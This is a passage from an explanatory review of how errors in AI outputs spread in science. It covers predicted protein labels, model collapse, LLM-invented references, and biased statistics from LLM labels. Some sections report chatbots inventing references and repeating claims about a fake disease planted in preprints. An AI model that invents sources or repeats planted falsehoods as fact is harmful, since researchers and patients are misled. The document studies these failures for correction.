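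Of the 245 failures, 119 contradicted published evidence. For example, the network labelled one protein as an enzyme for making mycothiol, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol. In the other 126 cases, the network had given the same few labels to many unrelated proteins. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of them resembles one, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network does not recognize a protein, it gives it a label that was common in its training set. They also examined which parts of each sequence had influenced the predictions. A few residues stood out in correct predictions, but hardly any did in wrong ones, so the network was making little use of the sequence in those cases.

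A program that copies from the nearest relative tends to get details wrong, and a specialist may be able to correct them. A label that the network assigned because it was common may have nothing to do with the protein. If such labels enter a database and become training data, they make the common labels even more common, and the next model is then more likely to assign them. Nobody has shown that this has happened with the *E. coli* predictions.

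Laboratory tests do not always show whether a prediction is right. DeepECTransformer's developers tested three of its predictions in the test tube and reported that all three were correct. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept one and consider another uncertain. The third protein, YciO, carries out the predicted reaction, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job in *E. coli*, and experiments in living cells show that YciO cannot replace that enzyme. The predicted label describes the protein's role in the cell, which the test-tube result did not establish.

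The 54% failure rate is high for such models because these proteins were hard cases that biologists had not managed to label. The models do much better on easier proteins. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering*, a review, reports that a model called CLEAN identified the exact functions of a little-studied group of enzymes with 87% accuracy in laboratory tests. But biologists most need predictions for the hard cases, where a wrong label is also least likely to contradict anything they already know.

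### Training on predicted structures

Predictions can be harmful as training data even when each one is very accurate. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied inverse folding models, which protein designers use to do AlphaFold's task in reverse. Given the shape of a protein's backbone, these models propose a sequence that would fold into it. The researchers trained each model once on measured structures and once on AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins, which differed from the measured structures by only about 0.2 Å on average. They then tested the models on measured backbones not used in training and calculated the share of residues in the real sequence that each model recovered. Random guessing among the 20 amino acids would recover 5%.

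| Model | Trained on measured structures | Trained on predictions | Trained on adjusted predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% |

Bond lengths and backbone angles vary less in AlphaFold's predictions than in measured structures. The inverse-folding models learned to rely on this regularity and did badly on structures that lacked it. The better a model was at picking up fine detail, the more its performance tended to drop, so PiFold went from first place to last.

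This systematic error is tiny in any one predicted structure, so a biologist who compared a few predictions with experiments would conclude that they were excellent. But a model trained on more of these predictions only learns the error more thoroughly.

The last column of the table shows that the damage is partly reversible. Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to repair measured structures that they had deliberately damaged, then ran AlphaFold's predictions through it. This hardly changed the shapes, but it recovered about two-thirds of the performance PiFold had lost. The experiment also tested an extreme case, because the models in the second column learned only from predictions. Tan and colleagues list ESM-IF, which was trained on millions of predicted structures, among the models that perform well.

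### Model collapse

Inverse folding involves one step from a model's output to another model's training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied many such steps, with each model learning from the previous model's output. They found that the models first lose rare cases and eventually produce output that is much less varied than the original data and bears little resemblance to it. They call this model collapse.

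Rare cases disappear even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly. Suppose one example in a thousand is of a rare type, and each model generates 1,000 examples to train the next. The chance that none is of the rare type is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the type is missing from the next model's training data, so neither that model nor any later one can generate it. Within ten generations, the chance of losing the type is about 84%. Real models also add their own errors, because they cannot represent the data exactly and training is imperfect.

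Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced sequences that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

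Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most experiments on collapse discard the old data in each round, whereas in practice new data usually accumulate beside the old. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When generated stories replaced the earlier data, the error on real test data rose from model to model. When generated stories were added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this, since purely generated datasets of the same growing size still led to worse models. A model of the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results.

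They also proved a result for linear models, which fit a weighted sum of the inputs to noisy data. When each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the total. Its random error therefore shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much as it would alone, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's, a multiple that never exceeds about 1.64. The table gives this multiple.

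| Training data for each new model | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest generated batch only | 10 | 100 | none |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Original data and all generated batches | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.64 |

This is a strong answer to random error, but it does not cover systematic error. Suppose each model also adds a fixed error *b* in the same direction. If new data are added to the old, the *n*-th model is off by *b*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which is 2.9*b* after ten models, 5.2*b* after 100, and has no upper limit. Keeping the original data still slows the growth greatly, since the error would reach 100*b* after 100 models if new data replaced the old. The share of wrong labels also keeps rising in the database where new entries copy random older ones, even though nobody deletes the 7,000 experimental labels.

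Some of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. In their experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Later work mostly concerns how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that adding fresh real data in every round is enough. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on a growing pile of generated data can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. A review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describes collapse as highly sensitive to even minimal shares of generated data. In contrast, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified mathematical model in which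 repeated training on generated data eventually produces a stable, structured dataset.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the word "collapse" has more than one meaning. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it in their proof only for error that grows without limit. A model can avoid that and still be noticeably worse than it would have been without the generated data. If a model loses the rare cases, that is serious for a scientist who studies rare proteins or diseases, even if the average error stays level.

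### When predictions make better training data

AlphaFold 3's developers made it more accurate in one respect by training it partly on another model's predictions. The model had generated false compact shapes for disordered regions. Measured structures could not easily correct this fault because experiments usually cannot locate the atoms in such regions, so experimenters leave them out. As Rathkopf recounts, the developers therefore added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier system that represents disordered regions as long, extended loops. They reported that this "greatly reduced the hallucination behaviour", though some remained.

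The loops are also wrong, but less misleading, and they gave AlphaFold 3 information that its measured training data lacked. The developers also knew which examples were predictions, chose them to correct a specific fault, and could test the result on proteins known to be disordered.

The harmful cases lack most of these features. An enzyme label copied from one protein to a similar one adds no information about the second protein beyond that similarity. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the predictions replaced measured structures that contained more detail. A researcher who trains a model on a large database may not separate experimental labels from inferred ones, even where the database marks the difference.

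Training a new model on earlier predictions therefore tends to reduce errors when the predictions supply something the real data lack and researchers test the new model against ground truth. It tends to amplify them when the predictions replace or outnumber real data and their errors are biased in the same direction.

How much harm the amplified errors have done is less clear. Pop and colleagues think database errors have had a limited effect on biology so far, because some errors cancel out, correct data outnumber incorrect data, and follow-up experiments catch some of the remaining errors. They add that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically, and that nobody has yet explored how far model collapse affects the classification tasks common in biology. Follow-up experiments can also catch errors only in the proteins that someone chooses to test, and most of the 253 million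 sequences in UniProt are unlikely to be tested.

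## Literature tools: invented references and repeated false claims

Wrong enzyme labels spread because programs and people copy them without checking the evidence, and claims in scientific papers spread in much the same way. An author cites an earlier paper to support a claim, and most readers trust the reference. Many researchers now ask an LLM to find the earlier papers, summarize them or write the reference list. The resulting references are sometimes to papers that do not exist, that do not support the claim, or that support it but are themselves wrong.

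### How a language model produces a reference

An LLM without a search tool cannot look papers up. As *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* explains, it generates references from statistical patterns in its training data, as it does any other text. Suppose a doctor asks for studies of a rare kind of seizure. The model might begin with a surname that is common in that field, continue with words that usually appear in such titles, and finish with a suitable journal and a recent year. If a famous paper appears thousands of times in the training data, the most likely continuation at each step is the correct one, so the reference is accurate. But when the relevant papers are obscure, the model may combine plausible details into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

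Invented references should therefore be most common on topics where little has been published. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In one, error rates exceeded 80% when the questions mentioned lower-income countries. In another, references in economics became less reliable as the questions became more specialized. The paper traces this research back to Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

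Newer models still invent references when they cannot search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain conditions. They switched search off and told the models not to invent anything. Two specialists tried to find all 300 papers. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Across the three models, 7% of the references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were invented, compared with 43% of those on seizures that resist nearly all treatment. These topic figures are rough because each is based on only 30 references.

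Even if only 8% of references are invented, a list of 30 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.92³⁰) of containing at least one, assuming each reference is independent. Other tests have found higher rates. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their references were invalid.

When a model has a search tool, the system sends a query to a search engine and adds the text of the results to the model's input. The model can then copy a title or web address from that text instead of composing one. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were real. On the same questions, DeepSeek invented 33% of its references and ChatGPT-4o invented 15%.

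But a model with a search tool does not always copy from the results, and *GhostCite* found that online search had no consistent effect on the share of invalid references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems, mostly models from 2025 with search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. This problem is fairly easy to fix. When three newer models could run a simple link checker on their own answers, dead links fell to under 1%.

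Making sure that the page behind the link supports the claim is much harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with references. The researchers then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
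| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

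These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Another LLM judged whether each page supported the claim and counted the claim as unsupported when it was uncertain, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The scoring also applied each reference to all the preceding sentences that had none, so some failures may be sentences the reference was never meant to support. Human authors make mistakes too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, though these include slips such as a wrong page number.

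Models with and without search therefore tend to need different checks. A reader can detect an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read and understand a real paper to find out whether it supports a claim. Large-scale audits of published papers have mostly looked for invented references, because a computer can check millions of titles.

### Two audits of published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The researchers searched two large databases for the title of each reference, used an LLM to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

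Some titles have no match even when people wrote every reference, because a program misreads the title or no database lists the source. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before LLMs came into wide use and counted only the increase since then. If 10 titles in 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 have none now, they would attribute 4 in 1,000 to LLMs but could not identify which 4 of the 14.

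The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the increase amounted to the following shares of all references:

- 0.21% in bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints
- 0.27% in PubMed Central
- 0.39% in arXiv, which holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science
- 1.91% in SSRN, which holds preprints in social science and law

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

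Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references get past the existing checks. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But 78.8% of the invented references still got through, which is unsurprising because moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real and editors would have had no reason to remove them.

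The other audit covers only biomedical papers. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, examined 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked references individually and counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not find its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026, when one paper in 277 had at least one.

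The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works, reports in *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of the papers were only months old at the time of the audit, and the publishers may not have known about the references, so the figure does not show that they refused to act.

Neither audit proves that an LLM wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people co-authored 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated topics. Still, LLMs are the most likely main cause. The rise began about when the first papers written with their help would have reached print. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in fields whose abstracts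 show more signs of LLM writing, with a correlation of 0.44. But such fields may cite more blog posts and software documentation, which databases often miss.

### Why the audits disagree

Both audits found a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. The table compares their results for PubMed Central, the only collection they both cover. Figures in the last two rows are partly calculated from each audit's average number of references per paper.

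| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 374,807 (a random 10% sample) | 2,471,758 |
| References covered | All academic references | Those with a PubMed number |
| What counts as invented | Rise in unmatched titles since LLMs | Single references missing from four databases |
| Period of the rate | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
| Share of references | 0.27% | 0.013% |
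| Invented references per 10,000 papers | about 1,400 | 51 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 20 per reference and 27 per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The dates cannot explain the difference in rates, because the lower rate comes from the later period.

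The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which the PubMed database gives to each paper it lists. This left out 23% of the references. Topaz and colleagues describe the omitted references as mostly websites, books and other sources that PubMed does not list, but invented papers would tend to be among them too. Publishers often add the number by looking the paper up, and they would find none for a paper that does not exist. The audit would then usually include an invented reference only if the LLM had also made up a number, or if someone had attached a different paper's number.

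Seifi and Seyfi's experiment supports part of this explanation. The models gave no identifier for 54% of the references they invented, compared with 26% of the others. But if the remaining 46% had kept their identifiers in print, the audit would have missed only about half of the invented references, and the rates would differ by a factor of two, not 20. The explanation therefore works only if most false identifiers disappear before publication, which nobody has measured.

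Topaz and colleagues also had to set strict rules. Topaz told a Chinese business reporter that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms at this scale (Lin, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). If the system had wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 real references, it would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references it found. The rules kept false alarms low, and in a check by three reviewers, 91% of the flagged references were fabricated. But Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references the rules missed.

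Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted invented references. They assume that only LLMs raised the share of unmatched titles after 2022. If authors also began to cite more sources that databases list late or not at all, the count would include those real sources.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an audit can badly overcount phantom references. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs led to no real source. After a reader's question, İlter rechecked the work and in November revised the figure to 0.14%. The original program had extracted the references from PDF files and joined identifiers to the text that followed, which made real identifiers look false. It had also found no references at all in 16 of the papers. When İlter checked the references flagged as phantoms against the authors' source files, none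 was invented.

Zhao and colleagues are less exposed to this kind of mistake. They used source files or structured records instead of PDFs for most of their papers, and misreading the same share of titles every year would not affect the increase. İlter's corrected figure is also closer to theirs, at about a third of their estimate for arXiv, where the 50 papers appeared, and about ten times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine. But 11 of the 13 invented references came from just two papers, so a different sample of 50 could easily have given a very different result.

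The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate of 146,932 is much less certain than it looks, because almost two-thirds of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025 were in PubMed Central, where the audits disagree. Checking a random sample of the references that Topaz and colleagues left out would test the main explanation with fairly little work. If Zhao and colleagues are right and nearly all the missing invented references are in that group, they make up about 1.2% of it, so a sample of 2,000 should contain about 24.

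Both audits probably miss invented references that are distorted versions of real papers. Nine of the 13 references that İlter found were of this kind. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct identifier but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that looks for similar titles may accept such a reference as real, and the correct identifier seems to confirm it.

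### Whether an invented reference matters

Many invented references do little direct damage. An experimental paper's findings depend on its own data, so if an invented reference in the introduction supports something everyone in the field already knows, deleting it doesn't change the findings.

The board of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made a similar point in January 2026, after GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found invented references in at least 53 of the papers accepted for the 2025 conference, or about 1%. The board replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to fill in the details. İlter's distorted references would fit this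 explanation.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) took the opposite view and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, because they cited papers that don't exist. ACL argued in a statement that a fabricated reference compromises the integrity of the whole paper. Authors who want to resubmit have to go through the normal process again.

The board's argument is reasonable for experiments and proofs but weak for review articles, which have no data of their own and depend on the papers they cite. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews cite more papers, so the rate per reference may be no higher, but a false reference does more harm in a review because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews. In one article on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references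 that the team could check were fabricated. The University of Eastern Finland adds that other articles, including systematic reviews that inform patient care, have already cited some of the fabricated references. Topaz told Lin that the team had not followed any patients and could not estimate how much harm the fabricated references had caused.

An invented reference can also be a sign of other problems in a paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post critical of the NeurIPS statement, discusses what readers can conclude about the rest of a paper that contains one. Suppose an author copies a reference list from an LLM without opening any of the papers, and a share *f* of the references are invented. For each invented reference, the list will contain on average (1 − *f*)/*f* real papers that the author has not read. With the rates that Seifi and Seyfi measured,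 this is about 11 unread papers for DeepSeek-V3, three for GPT-5.3 and one for Grok-4. An invented reference is therefore a worse sign if it comes from a model that invents fewer of them, because it implies more unread papers. None of this applies if the author had read the papers and used the LLM only to format the list.

Even careful authors can miss invented references. Topaz began the audit after a chatbot inserted one into a commentary it was helping to polish. Topaz knew about the problem and had checked the references, but only the journal's editor noticed the false one.

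Invented references can also become harder to detect as they spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. A researcher who looks up an invented title may therefore find an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so their audit would miss the invented references that have spread furthest. Later LLMs may also learn invented references from their training data.

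The real papers that an LLM recommends may also be biased towards prominent scientists. When invented references named real scientists, those scientists had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias among the real references in the same papers. Researchers cannot detect this systematic error by checking whether a paper exists. If many of them use LLMs to find literature, they will all tend to overlook the same less famous work.

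### An invented disease

An accurate reference can still spread a falsehood if the paper it cites is false. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested in early 2024 whether chatbots would repeat claims from such a paper.

Osmanovic Thunström's team made up a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. The team wrote about it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints were full of jokes. Their lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

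By April 2024, several chatbots were treating the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched it. Some of the questions behind these answers named the disease, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as genuine in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström says in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light, and the preprint server has taken down both preprints.

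The experiment had no control group, so the answers to questions that named bixonimania are only weak evidence of the preprints' effect. A chatbot might describe any disease a user names, even if nobody has ever written about it. The team could have tested this by making up a second disease, publishing nothing about it, and asking the chatbots about both.

The other answers are stronger evidence. A chatbot is unlikely to come up with the word "bixonimania" by chance, so if it produced the word when given only symptoms, the planted texts must have reached it. But the experiment does not show how often this would happen to an ordinary user. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström describes informal conversations in which the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after Osmanovic Thunström had ruled those out and mentioned long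 hours at a screen.

It is also unclear how the texts reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how false claims enter an LLM's training data. However, the chatbots repeated the claims within a few months, and developers usually stop collecting training data some time before they release a model. Live web search therefore seems more likely, at least for the earliest answers. The route matters because a search tool can stop finding a preprint as soon as the server removes it, but a trained model may keep repeating its claims.

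The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the preprints from that of the blog posts, since the team published both. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but describes no measurements from before and after it appeared. Nobody has shown that the article cites the preprints because an AI tool found them. It may cite papers that nobody who wrote it had read, a practice that existed long before chatbots. The chatbots' answers also came from 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

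Researchers could run a more rigorous version by inventing perhaps 20 diseases, publishing preprints about ten of them chosen at random, and asking each chatbot the same questions about all 20 many times. The difference in answers between the two groups would measure the effect of publication. However, this would add more false diseases to the medical literature.

The case still shows that a literature tool can pass researchers' tests while citing an unreliable source. A chatbot that accurately repeated a claim from one of the bixonimania preprints and linked to it would have passed all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests, which check whether the link works, the page is on topic and the page supports the claim. A tool that accurately summarized the *Nature* paper on cancer microbes would pass too, even though the journal has retracted the paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a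 survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim through the reference and the relevant passage to the reliability of the source.

Anyone who read the preprints as far as the methods section would have learned that they were a hoax. The cancer paper contained no such warning, and critics had to re-analyze the original data to expose it.

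## Statistics computed from AI-made labels

Many researchers who use an LLM to read papers also use one to label their data. Political scientists ask it which of 50,000 social-media posts criticize the government. Similarly, astronomers use image classifiers to pick out spiral galaxies, and biologists use AlphaFold to label parts of proteins as ordered or disordered. These researchers then run ordinary statistics on the labels, as if people or instruments had produced them. Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that this can seriously bias the results even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

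### How accurate labels can reverse a conclusion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new antibiotic causes more rashes than an old one. They have the medical notes of 10,000 patients on each drug, and ask an LLM to mark every patient who had a rash. In fact, 1,000 patients on the new drug and 800 on the old one had a rash. The LLM never marks a rash that isn't there, but doctors who prescribe the new drug often use an abbreviation that it misses. It misses 35% of the rashes on the new drug and 5% of those on the old one, so it counts 650 patients with a rash on the new drug and 760 on the old one. The new drug now seems to cause significantly fewer rashes, although 98% of the 20,000 labels are correct.

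The measured difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the difference between their average errors. Here the true difference is 2.0 percentage points, and the average errors are −3.5 points for the new drug and −0.4 for the old one, so the measured difference is 2.0 − 3.5 + 0.4 = −1.1 points. Neither the overall accuracy nor the overall average error reveals this bias. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example where the labels are too high by δ/2 in one group and too low by δ/2 in the other, so the errors average zero but the estimated difference is off by δ.

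A systematic error of the same size in both groups cancels out when the groups are compared, but it biases an estimate of the average. Random errors shrink the measured difference between groups but do not reverse it. If a model flips each yes-or-no label with probability *f*, the measured difference is on average 1 − 2*f* times the true one, or 70% of it when *f* is 15%.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients in a similar drug study, with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale. They compared three imaginary labellers.

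| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth.

Real labelling methods make errors of this kind. Researchers who have no record of people's race often estimate it from their surnames and neighbourhoods. Argyle and Barber showed in 2024 that the standard method too often classifies members of minorities as white if they live in wealthier, more educated areas. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) confirms this and finds that the error makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. For outcomes tied to geography, estimates based on an LLM's labels were closer to the true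 gaps. AI labels can therefore improve on the method they replace, and researchers need to compare the errors of both.

### How much depends on the choice of model

Yang and Wang also re-analyzed two published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from eight LLMs. In one, a trial of a reading programme, the estimated effect was 0.44 when human graders scored the pupils' essays. Scores from all eight LLMs also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

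The other study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original crowdworkers' labels showed that it does. Labels from some models gave the same result, but those from two of the eight gave the opposite. Deciding whether a news item credits an official takes judgement, and the crowdworkers' labels may be wrong too. But a researcher who had used only one of these models would not have known that another would reverse the finding. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Some models are too lenient when they label harmful content and others lean towards neutral labels, so switching models during a project may reverse the result even if the analysis stays the same.

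Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had trusted labels, mostly made by people. 18 LLMs labelled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compared two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They tested each with the trusted labels and with each set of LLM labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

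| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The "false difference" column covers hypotheses for which the trusted labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and the smallest models did barely better than random guessing. More accurate labels usually lowered the risk, but in one task some labels that scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

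For almost every hypothesis, some choice of model and prompt led to a wrong result. Where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found a statistically significant one for 94% of the hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. These rates are high partly because each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations. But even with only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for about 70% of the hypotheses. Giving the model examples or more detailed instructions hardly changed the average risk, so researchers cannot rely on careful prompting to prevent these errors.

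The overall 31% risk of a wrong conclusion probably makes the labels look worse than they are. A result counts as wrong if its *p* value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, and the error rate approached 70% near the 0.05 significance threshold. When Baumann and colleagues replaced the LLM labels with a random sample of 1,000 trusted labels, about 20% of the conclusions still differed from those based on the full data, because small samples miss real differences. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, and stronger ones may do better.

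GPT-4o's labels produced false differences more than three times as often as random guessing did, which suggests that its errors often differed between the groups. With only 100 trusted labels and no LLM, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can keep most of the benefit of cheap labels if people check a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the sample to estimate the model's average error and subtract it from the model's result. For an average or a percentage, the estimate is

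(model's average on all *N* cases) − (model's average error on *n* checked cases).

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 30% of them positive. People and the model both label a separate random sample of 500 texts from the same source. The model marks 155 positive and the people mark 120. The model has 47 false positives and 12 false negatives, so its labels are 88% accurate. It overestimates the share of positives by (47 − 12)/500, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 7% = 23%.

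The margin of error has two parts, because chance affects both the 500 checked texts and the 10,000 others. With 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(*V*ₑ/*n* + *V*ₘ/*N*),

where *V*ₑ is the variance of the model's errors and *V*ₘ is the variance of its labels. An error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, so *V*ₑ = 59/500 − 0.07² = 0.113. *V*ₘ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
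| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23% | ±3.1 points |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise, but it is probably wrong by about 7 points. People would have to label about 740 texts to reach a margin of 3.1 points without the model.

The correction works for any model, because it measures the errors instead of making assumptions about them. If the model is bad, the estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error is wide. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other statistics.

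Researchers can correct a comparison by having people check a sample of the labels from each group. In the antibiotic example, checking 500 patients per drug would give a corrected difference that on average equals the true 2.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Using the human labels alone, the margin would be about 3.5, too wide to show that the drugs differ. The correction does not identify the patients whose rashes the model missed, so the errors remain in the individual labels for anyone who reuses them.

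### AlphaFold's predictions as labels

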